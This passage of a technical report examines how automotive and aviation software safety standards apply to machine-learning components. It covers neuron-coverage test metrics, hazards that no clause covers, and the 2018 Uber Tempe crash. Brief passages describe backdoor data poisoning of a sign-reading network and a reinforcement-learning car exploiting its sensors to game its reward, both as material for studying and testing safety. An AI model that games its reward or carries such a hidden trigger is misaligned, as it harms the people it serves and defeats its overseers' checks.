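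But there are good safety reasons for the restriction that don't depend on ISO 26262. Assessors can understand a complex system more easily when it consists of parts with known functions, and engineers can combine proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more data than training a system with a programmed architecture.

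Separate parts also give engineers places to install safeguards. Salay and Czarnecki describe a car with a learned pedestrian detector and a crude backup rule that treats anything less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian. When the detector's confidence is low, the car uses the backup rule and drives more cautiously. This works only if the system has a distinct output for "pedestrian". Engineers can also monitor an end-to-end network, but a monitor that receives only the steering commands may not detect a missed pedestrian until the car is already heading toward the person.

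These reasons support a narrower rule than the one in the summary, which is that engineers must be able to check the important intermediate results. Some developers now train a driving network as a whole but have it output the positions and predicted movements of nearby objects along with its planned path. A ban on learning above the component level would exclude this design. Under the narrower rule, an assessor would ask whether the planned path depends on the reported objects, since the network might report a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them.

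### End-to-end driving in 2025 and 2026

Companies have meanwhile put end-to-end driving on public roads. In 2024 Tesla replaced the hand-written code for city driving in its Full Self-Driving software with a neural network trained end to end, and in June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. The British company Wayve also uses end-to-end learning in its driving software. ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States, so even a clear prohibition in the standard would not have kept these systems off American roads.

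In September 2026 the US road safety agency was investigating Tesla's deployment of its Cybercab in Austin, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026). The dispute concerns federal vehicle standards, for which manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the process for getting an exemption. A month later Walford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a Tesla, reportedly in FSD mode, had struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California.

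Neither case settles whether the 2017 advice was right. An investigation into certification provides little evidence about how a network should be built, and one death is not enough to calculate a crash rate. A fair test would compare serious crashes per mile for end-to-end and component-based systems on similar roads, with similar human supervision. Deployment does show that end-to-end systems can drive well enough to sell, but Salay and colleagues were worried about whether an assessor can establish beforehand that such a system is safe.

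### Stating clauses by intent

Many of the failed rows concern imperative programming, the style of languages such as C and Java, in which a program consists of commands that change stored values. Salay and colleagues observe that Part 6 is biased towards this style, and that the bias also makes it hard to accept functional and logic programming, which are also mature. Functional programs, for example, routinely use recursion, in which a function calls itself, but the table of design principles advises against it. If an established way of writing software fails the same row as a neural network, the failure mainly shows that both differ from C and is little evidence that either is dangerous.

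Aviation has a similar problem. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review that also draws on workshops with car and truck makers, describes a NASA report on adaptive systems. According to that report, aviation relies heavily on coverage tests of imperative source code, which are hard to interpret for AI algorithms.

As a remedy, Salay and colleagues propose describing each technique by its intent and maturity. The rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so the standard could specify "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and leave the choice to the developer. This would address much of the criticism of their own percentages and make clear what any proposed substitute has to achieve.

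ISO 26262 already states the purpose of at least some of its design principles, which DO-178C often does not do for its own requirements. The requirement that introduces the ten design principles lists eight properties they should produce, including simplicity, readability, robustness and testability. Salay and Czarnecki find all eight properties relevant to machine learning, even though the ten principles are not.

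The word "accepted" is hard to apply to machine learning. Someone writing a functional program can point to established rules for keeping it clear, but Salay and Czarnecki report that most good practice in machine learning has yet to reach consensus, so the developer of a neural network has much less to point to. An assessor who insists on maturity will reject most of what that developer offers, and one who doesn't might accept a tidy diagram of the network's layers as evidence of clarity. Stating the intent improves the question, but somebody still has to find techniques that achieve it.

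Their 2018 report shows how this works for specifications. Since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, they replace the demand for a complete specification with requirements for the data and the strongest partial specification that the developers can write. A partial specification is a formal rule that every output must obey. One kind, an invariant, requires the output to stay the same when the input is changed in a given way. This can be written F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the classifier, I is an image and g is the change. For example, if g shifts the image by one pixel, an image classified as a pedestrian must still be classified as one.

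Such a rule covers images that no one has collected, which a training set can't do. But many obvious rules are hard to write. To check that a pedestrian has two legs and a head, for example, a program must first recognise legs and heads, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians.

The report also adds requirements that have no counterpart in the original standard. Developers must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, show that the features it uses are causally related to the right answer, and find out whether it passed each test for the right reason. They must also justify using machine learning at all. If a function can be fully specified, such as detecting any obstacle within ten metres, they must program it. The report's reasons are that learned components are still immature, lack complete specifications and are hard to interpret.

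All of these figures describe an edition that ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) replaced, and a third edition is under way. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) anticipated that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers separately. The consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028 and reports about 300 comments on Part 6, more than on any other part. The revision could add phases and test methods specifically for machine learning, as Iyenghar (2025) proposes in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, but this would lengthen the list of techniques. It could instead state techniques by intent, which would probably shorten the list and leave more for each developer to justify.

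## Replacing a code-based clause with a neural-network equivalent

When a clause doesn't work for a learned component, the analyst usually proposes a substitute. The substitutes for DO-178C's clauses on structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have exercised, show how this can go wrong. A single test can exercise all of a neural network's code while revealing almost nothing about the network, so researchers have designed many similar measures for the network's internal parts and tested how well they work.

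### What the clause asks of ordinary code

Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* sets out the structural coverage the standard requires at each level. Level D requires none. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning every statement runs at least once. Level B requires decision coverage, so every decision, such as the check in an "if" statement, must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

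Suppose a program brakes a taxiing aircraft according to this rule:

brake if (stop sign OR crew button) AND aircraft moving

Four tests are enough for MC/DC. Their pattern follows an example by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

| Test | Stop sign | Crew button | Aircraft moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
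| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Test 2 alone gives statement coverage, because it reaches the brake command. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage. Tests 1 to 4 together give MC/DC. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the sign, tests 3 and 4 only in the button, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the aircraft is moving. The outcome changes in each pair, so the condition that differs must be the cause.

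If the programmer had accidentally inverted the button signal, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but tests 3 and 4 would fail. MC/DC requires both of the failing tests because no other pair isolates the button.

Coverage analysis lists the code that the tests did not reach. Holloway stresses that it isn't a form of testing. For example, the program might contain a forgotten maintenance command that disables the brake. No requirement mentions the command, so no test based on the requirements triggers it, but the analysis lists its code. An engineer can then read that code and decide whether to delete it, write the missing requirement or add a test.

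The reasons for this clause are better documented than most. The two main purposes given in DO-178C and its companion document are to check how thorough the requirements-based tests are and to help show that the code contains no unintended functions. The choice of measure for each level has less support. The companion document says only that statement coverage for Level C was "deemed satisfactory" by the committee. For Level A, the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in the software, but testing every combination of conditions was impractical, so MC/DC was a compromise based on experience from three aircraft programs.

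### Why a network passes so easily

The program that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that repeats the same few lines for every image and for each of the network's small computing units, called neurons. These lines multiply the neuron's incoming numbers by weights, add up the results and apply a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

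In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. One randomly chosen input ran every line of code in most of the networks, and ten inputs were enough for all 15. Even modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is easy to satisfy. If a programmer writes ReLU as "if the sum is negative, output zero", that decision has only one condition, and a single image usually produces both positive and negative sums.

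A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which aren't code statements. A network that misreads stop signs runs the same lines of code as one that reads them correctly. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore judge DO-178C's structural coverage objectives achievable but "not representative" for neural-network code. This judgment fits none of the usual three groups. An analyst who asks only whether a developer can meet the clause would write "applies", and the summary would omit the gap.

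### Two measures modelled on code coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The vertical bars mean "the number of".

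*DeepXplore* treats each neuron as a feature detector, so activating one exercises a rule the network has learned. In its example, a network that tells faces from cars might mistake a clown for a car, and ordinary test images would miss the error because they never activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together. But neuron coverage counts neurons individually, so a pale face and a red car could cover both neurons without testing them together.

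*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. The corresponding adaptation of MC/DC is sign-sign coverage, which Sun and colleagues introduced. It considers pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two inputs cover the pair (i, j) if they meet three conditions:

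- Neuron i changes sign between the two inputs.
- Every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign.
- Neuron j in the next layer changes sign.

The score is the number of covered pairs divided by the total number of pairs. As in MC/DC, the aim is to show that i affects j independently.

### A small network worked by hand

One of the examples in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The sums in the first hidden layer are:

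a1 = 4x + y
a2 = −2y
a3 = −x + y

ReLU turns these into A1, A2 and A3 by replacing negative values with zero. The second layer then computes:

b1 = 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3
b2 = 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3
b3 = −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3

ReLU turns these into B1, B2 and B3. The last column of the table shows how many neurons the tests have activated so far, with a threshold of 0.

| Input (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Activated so far |
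|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 5 of 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 of 6 |

Three inputs give 100% neuron coverage. With a threshold of 1, the same inputs cover only 4 of 6 neurons, or 67%, because A1 and A3 never exceed 1. If an engineer doubles the weights going into those two neurons and halves the weights coming out, the network's answers stay exactly the same, but A1 and A3 reach 2 and coverage rises to 100%. The figure therefore depends partly on internal scaling that has no effect on behavior. A threshold of 0 avoids this problem but often makes the target too easy. Sun and colleagues note that a few training images can be enough to reach it.

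Sign-sign coverage has a different weakness. Take the first two inputs and the pair (A1, B1). The sums a1 and b1 both change sign, a1 from 0.4 to −1 and b1 from 0.8 to −14. The sum a2 goes from 0, which counts as positive, to 2, and a3 stays negative. The pair is therefore covered, and Sun and colleagues use it to illustrate their definition.

However, A1 didn't cause b1's change of sign. Its fall from 0.4 to 0 lowers b1 by 0.8, to 0, which still counts as positive. The rise in A2 lowers b1 by another 14, making it negative. Holding the other conditions fixed in the braking program leaves only one possible cause. The network's other neurons can change in value even when their signs stay the same, so the two inputs don't isolate a cause.

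### Do the measures track real faults?

Early results for neuron coverage looked favorable. In a network with 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46. Neuron coverage therefore responds to variety in the tests. They also built a tool that alters images until similar networks disagree about them, and it found thousands of errors. When they set the tool to increase neuron coverage as well, the altered images moved 7% to 30% further from the originals. They took this as a sign of greater diversity, though a larger change to an image doesn't necessarily expose a different kind of fault. The tool also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

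Sun and colleagues tested ten digit-reading networks and reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%. Between 6% and 19% of the generated test pairs contained adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person wouldn't notice but the network changes its answer. Their search method does find such inputs, but these results don't show that a test set with higher coverage contains more of them than another set of the same size.

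Test-set size affects neuron coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that earlier researchers had added adversarial images to a test set and credited those images with the rise in coverage, although any extra images might have had the same effect. They tested this with sectioned neuron coverage, a finer measure that divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Coverage was 58.5% with 5,000 ordinary images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

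They then fixed the size of the test sets and varied the proportion of adversarial inputs. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, covering images, driving and speech, and several methods of altering inputs, which gave 29 settings with 500 test sets each. In every setting they calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the proportion of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that coverage tends to fall as the proportion rises. The table gives the results for sets of 1,000 inputs.

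| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Settings at 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 of 29 |
| Sectioned neuron coverage | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 of 29 |
| Strong activation coverage (neurons pushed above their training maximum) | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 of 29 |
| Surprise coverage (range of unfamiliarity compared with the training data) | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 of 29 |

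The first three measures count internal parts, as code coverage does, and were also poor at tracking the share of inputs the network got wrong. Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of the main experiment because it takes too long to calculate for large networks.

Surprise coverage did much better, but it was unstable. It requires an upper limit, beyond which inputs count as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of values, the correlations for one image network, which had been between 0.54 and 0.71, fell to between −0.83 and −0.86. No guidance existed on where to set the limit.

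Adversarial examples are also an odd stand-in for the faults that matter most in an aircraft, where the usual danger is a wrong output on an ordinary image. The results for coverage on ordinary images are no better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

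*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the 19 empirical studies available by May 2025. Several found that neuron coverage rises with the number of different classes in a test set, which supports the original idea. The evidence that coverage tracks errors is weaker. In a 2024 study that kept test sets the same size, surprise coverage tracked errors but measures based on neuron outputs did not. In a 2025 study, researchers altered inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and counted how often the answer changed anyway. Some coverage measures tracked this count, but not consistently across datasets, test-set sizes and kinds of alteration.

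Newer measures also have problems. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of NLC's underlying formula can fall when developers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests.

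Yuan and colleagues kept the score from falling by ignoring any test that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. More than 89% of the total score also came from the last layer, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan and colleagues had validated NLC. One check assumed that a set of slightly altered images, which don't change the network's answers, must be weaker than the original test set, and NLC ranked it lower. Kim and colleagues introduced typical developer mistakes to produce 101 faulty networks. The original images detected 44 of them and altered images of this kind detected 46, a tiny difference but enough to undermine the assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend judging future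 measures by whether they track real or injected faults.

### Whether this is a double standard

A defender of neuron coverage could object that ordinary code coverage hasn't been proven effective either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that how far it ensures correct software is arguable, and there are no public figures on what any single DO-178C objective contributes.

This objection has some force, but code coverage has a use that doesn't depend on such a correlation. It shows which code the tests didn't run, and an engineer can read that code and ask why it is there. When neuron coverage shows that a neuron stayed inactive, the engineer can look for an input that activates it, but usually can't tell whether any requirement calls for that neuron.

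Neuron coverage also can't reveal a feature that the network never learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may score highly on coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If neither set includes wheelchair users, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and coverage can still be 100%. Code coverage can't detect missing code either, but in ordinary software a requirement about wheelchair users would lead to a test, which would fail if the code were missing.

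Neuron coverage keeps the form of the original clause, a percentage of internal parts with a target of 100%, but loses most of its function. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicts that measures of this kind will enter certification procedures more easily, partly because they resemble established ones. The resemblance may help a committee to agree, but it isn't evidence that the measure works.

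### A test for substitutes

Before accepting a substitute, an analyst should name the rationale of the original clause, explain how the substitute serves it, and show by experiment that it does. The first step is the hard one for many DO-178C clauses because nobody recorded the reasons for them. The rationale for structural coverage is fairly easy to name, but the clause has two main purposes, so the analyst has to complete the other two steps for each.

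Neuron coverage is meant to measure how thorough tests are, on the theory that tests which activate more neurons exercise more of what the network has learned. This is plausible, but the experiments mostly don't support it. A fair experiment would hold the number of tests constant, fix all thresholds in advance, and include both ordinary errors and injected faults. It would also compare coverage with an alternative that takes little compute, such as choosing the inputs for which the network's predictions are least certain. Guo and colleagues describe two studies in which that alternative generally beat coverage, and one in which a version of surprise coverage did better.

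Measures of input variety look more promising than neuron coverage. According to Kim and colleagues, a measure that counts combinations of input features correlates strongly with fault detection. This measure may be the better substitute for code coverage, although it resembles it less.

Varied inputs reveal an unintended function only if one of them happens to trigger it. An experiment could train a sign-reading network to misread any sign with a small yellow sticker, run ordinary tests on it, and check whether an engineer can identify the sticker as the trigger by examining the neurons that stayed inactive. Most of the 19 studies measure something else, and the survey lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, for only one of them.

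Pei and colleagues came close with a digit-recognition network trained on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. They generated images that this network classified as ones but a clean network classified as nines, then searched the training data for similar images, which identified 95.6% of the corrupted examples. The result is impressive, but the method relied on comparing the two networks, and a developer who already had the clean one would use it instead.

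If no substitute proves adequate for one of the clause's purposes, the analyst should record that purpose as unmet. The developer can then look for another safeguard or keep the component out of functions where the gap matters.

### Using coverage to generate tests

Even critics accept that coverage measures may help generate tests. Kim and colleagues think NLC could still guide automatic test generators, despite its flaws as a criterion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. It confirmed that coverage-guided generators are less effective than those that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which small input changes affect its output most. But retraining on the gradient-based examples didn't repair the defects that the coverage-guided generators had found, so each approach finds something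 the other misses.

The benefit of neuron coverage is still uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite work by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which pursuing neuron coverage produced inputs that were less natural and was sometimes associated with worse fault detection. Guo and colleagues conclude that how coverage contributes to generators has not been explored enough.

If a test generator finds an image that makes the sign reader fail, the failure is real however the generator found it. A clause has to support a different inference, that developers who have reached the target have tested enough. *DeepXplore* reached 100% neuron coverage on three large image classifiers in about 45 seconds each on a laptop, starting from 35 images and leaving out layers whose neurons were hard to activate. The method produces useful tests quickly, but coverage that is this easy to reach is a poor reason to stop testing.

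## Hazards that no clause asks about

Even if analysts found a proven substitute for every clause that fails for learned components, and their gap analysis then listed no gaps, the system could still be dangerous. A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm, and the older standards have no clause for some hazards of learned systems.

### Searching from clauses to gaps

Let C be the clauses of the baseline standard, and let H be the hazards of the system that will contain the learned component. A gap analysis goes through C and produces the set

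G = {c ∈ C : the learned component cannot meet c}

The hazards that the standard misses form a different set:

U = {h ∈ H : no clause in C addresses h}

A clause-by-clause gap analysis identifies problem clauses in a standard. The analyst never has to list the hazards themselves, so the method offers no way to find hazards that no clause covers. Judging each clause more accurately would not reveal them either.

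Take a car that steers itself along highways with a learned lane detector while the driver supervises. Suppose C has only two clauses: engineers must test the software against its requirements, and they must not use one variable name for two things. H has three hazards:

- The detector loses the lane markings when the sun is low.
- Two years after the sale, the road authority starts marking construction zones with orange lines, which were absent from the training images.
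- The driver stops watching the road because the car has steered well for months.

If the requirements mention low sun, the testing clause covers the first hazard. G contains only the rule about variable names, which is a harmless gap. U contains the orange lines and the inattentive driver, either of which could cause a crash.

Closing gaps in G can even make over-reliance worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research finding that people who supervise automation notice failures less reliably when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lane detector fails once in 100 hours and the driver misses one failure in 50, so that one failure goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours. Engineers then make the detector ten times as reliable, but the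 driver watches less and misses one failure in five. The rate of uncorrected failures is unchanged, even though the detector has improved by every measure in the standard.

The one-direction argument has an exception. Some standards contain clauses that require developers to look for hazards, and these give an analyst a reason to think about H. Salay and colleagues raised the problem of complacent drivers when they examined the part of ISO 26262 on hazard analysis. Their classification of the 75 software techniques would not have led them to it. How much an analyst finds this way still depends on what the standard counts as a hazard.

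### Correct software can be unsafe

Graydon and Holloway give examples of software that is correct, meaning it meets its requirements, but could make a vehicle less safe. To save money, designers may put an aircraft function into an unrelated unit with spare computing power, and the crew then struggles to connect the unit's error messages with the symptoms they see. A car radio that gets louder at high speed needs a data link to the engine's electronics, and attackers might use that link to reach the lights or brakes.

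The difference is larger for learned components, because their correctness is usually a matter of degree. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each recognize 99% of the people in a test set. The first makes its mistakes at random, so if a person appears in ten successive frames, the chance of missing that person in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The second makes all its mistakes on people pushing bicycles, and misses them in every frame. Both detectors meet a requirement of 99%, but the second is far more likely to cause a death.

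DO-178C nevertheless argues from correctness to safety. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind the standard, they found a conclusion about safety that rested only on premises about correctness. They consider this step unjustified in general but justified in DO-178C, because of a separate process that the standard takes for granted. The full argument is:

1. The software's requirements include everything needed for an adequate level of safety.
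2. The software meets its requirements.
3. Therefore, the software is adequately safe.

DO-178C covers only whether software correctly implements its requirements. System safety engineers are responsible for whether those requirements are safe. They analyze the aircraft as a whole, supply the requirements and set the assurance level. Even at Level D, software developers who add a requirement must report it to those engineers, who check its effect on safety. If the system requirements overlook or demand a dangerous state, a team may follow DO-178C and still produce software that allows or causes that state.

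### Whether the safety process can cover the rest

The best defense of a clause-by-clause analysis is that the missing hazards were always outside the software standard's scope. A software standard need not cover the driver's attention, just as it need not cover the tires. Dividing the work this way also helps because not every programmer has to be a safety expert. On this view, U may be large for DO-178C alone but small once the analyst adds the system safety standards.

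This is a good reply for functions that engineers can specify completely, but it is weaker for a function such as recognizing pedestrians, which nobody can. The training data settle the details, so the people who choose the data are in effect writing requirements. Whether to include people pushing bicycles is a safety decision, although it looks like routine data collection. In conventional development, the team would report a new requirement to the safety engineers, but here the team has no written requirement to report.

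Safety engineers also need information that exists only after training. To judge the two detectors above, they need more than the 99% figure. The development team has to find out which people each detector misses and in what conditions. The safety engineers might then add another sensor or keep the car off certain roads. If the team retrains the network instead, it may make different mistakes, which the safety engineers have to assess again. The two groups therefore have to keep exchanging information, whereas the argument above calls only for a finished set of requirements.

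Holloway and Graydon give a more general reason to doubt that the two processes can stay separate. As designers give software more functions, it may become too closely connected to the rest of the system. They also warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in a field where software developers usually write their own requirements. A machine-learning team that chooses its own training data is in much the same position.

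The assurance level also depends on the safety process. The runway-sign reader falls under Level D because the pilot can still look out of the window, so an analyst who starts from Level D assumes that pilots will keep looking. If pilots come to trust the reader and look out less often, Level D may be too low, and meeting every Level D objective would not reveal the problem.

The division of work can therefore continue if safety engineers and machine-learning developers keep exchanging results. But a gap analysis of the software clauses can't show whether they do, and its readers may take a short list of gaps as a sign that the whole system is nearly ready.

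### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 is broader than DO-178C because its Part 3 sets out its own hazard analysis. The standard's definition of a hazard limits that analysis, because it covers only harm that could result when the "item", the vehicle system that the developers are analyzing, malfunctions. Graydon and Holloway illustrate the limit with electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids. The standard governs how a manufacturer designs and implements the system but not the decision whether to fit it, which may matter more for safety.

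Salay and colleagues applied this definition to the hazards of machine learning and found that some unusual ones fit. For example, developers might train a car by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and penalize it for driving too close to other cars. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The standard covers this behavior because it comes from a fault in the reward function.

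Driver complacency is a more familiar hazard but a weaker example, because Part 3 does tell developers to reduce the risk from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops monitoring the steering. Salay and colleagues think this may be too simple. Automation can change how people behave and weaken their driving skills, so a driver may be unable to take over when necessary, even without a malfunction or misuse. They recommend broadening the definition of hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle.

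ISO 21448 now fills much of this gap. It first appeared in 2019 as a preliminary specification and in 2022 as a full standard. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk that remains when nothing has broken. It covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification, from limits on performance (such as a camera that sees poorly in glare) and from foreseeable misuse. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn one of these weaknesses into dangerous behavior. They think of driving scenarios as falling into four groups:

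| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Improve the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable | Search for these scenarios, for example with simulations and road tests |
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the system behaves well | No action needed |

In the highway example, low sun is a known hazardous scenario. The orange lines are an unknown one until somebody thinks of them or meets them on the road. The group of unknown hazardous scenarios is close to the set U. ISO 21448 requires developers to search this group and make it smaller, but no search can prove that it is empty.

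An analyst who adds ISO 21448 to the baseline will therefore find clauses about hazards that arise without a malfunction. This weakens the one-direction argument in the case of cars, but the analyst still has to do the search that those clauses describe, because marking the instruction to look for unknown scenarios as "applies" doesn't identify any.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The system could drive only on routes Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. These limits formed its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work.

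According to the NTSB, the system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for a driver who reacted within 3.5 seconds to stop in time, but it had difficulty predicting where she would go.

The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goals of that class and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and its designers had not given pedestrians the possible goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The vehicle's data show the result:

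| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
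| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary maneuvers. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s² only if this would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

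The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. When the emergency began, the car was traveling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph) and was about 22 meters from the point of impact. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², its speed at that point would have been

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

That is about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If the car had started braking immediately but kept to that limit, it would still have been going about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped very little. Each rule is understandable if false alarms are the main worry, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection in an emergency.

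The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also named contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate safety culture and poor state oversight, and criticized several design decisions. The next table starts with each hazard and lists any clauses that address it, assuming that Uber had applied the software clauses of DO-178C or ISO 26262, although neither was compulsory for a test car.

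| What investigators found | Would a software clause have raised it? |
|---|---|
| The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | Only if a requirement mentioned them |
| The system discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed | Perhaps, through a design review or a test with unstable classifications |
| The system delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften a collision | No, because the software followed its design |
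| Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | No, because this decision concerned the whole vehicle |
| The operator watched her phone | No |
| Uber had replaced two operators with one and rarely checked the in-car videos | No |
| Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan | No, although the management part of ISO 26262 covers safety culture |
| Arizona did not review developers' safety plans before tests | No |

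People at Uber already knew about the hazard in the first row. The company's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained the operators who supervised the software to handle such pedestrians, using motorized dummies on a closed course, but did not design the software to handle them. Someone doing a gap analysis of the software would have had no reason to compare its design with the operators' training.

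Uber switched off Volvo's safety systems during automated driving because their radars used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and because the brake unit could not prioritize commands from two systems. No federal vehicle standard required the Volvo systems, so the car still met all the standards that applied to it, even though it had lost an important protection. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

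The operator's inattention was also foreseeable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show for the whole trip was still plain misconduct, but a company that knows some operators will do this has to plan for it.

One accident can't show how often software clauses miss the important hazards. Decisions around the software mattered a great deal in the crash the NTSB investigated, and the same clauses would look much better if tested against an accident caused by a coding error. The number of rows marked "No" also depends on how finely one divides the findings. But the crash does show that several serious hazards can be present at once when no component has reported a failure.

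### Accidents as failures of control

Traditional hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of events, often starting with a part that fails. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each can fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start with a dangerous event and work back to the combinations of failures or conditions that could cause it. An analyst who looks only for broken parts would find little to explain the Tempe crash.

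Nancy Leveson has been developing an alternative since 2004. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find the scenarios that lead to losses, as other hazard analysis techniques are, but is based on a very different theory of what causes accidents. In that theory, accidents happen when the people and machines that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits, called safety constraints.

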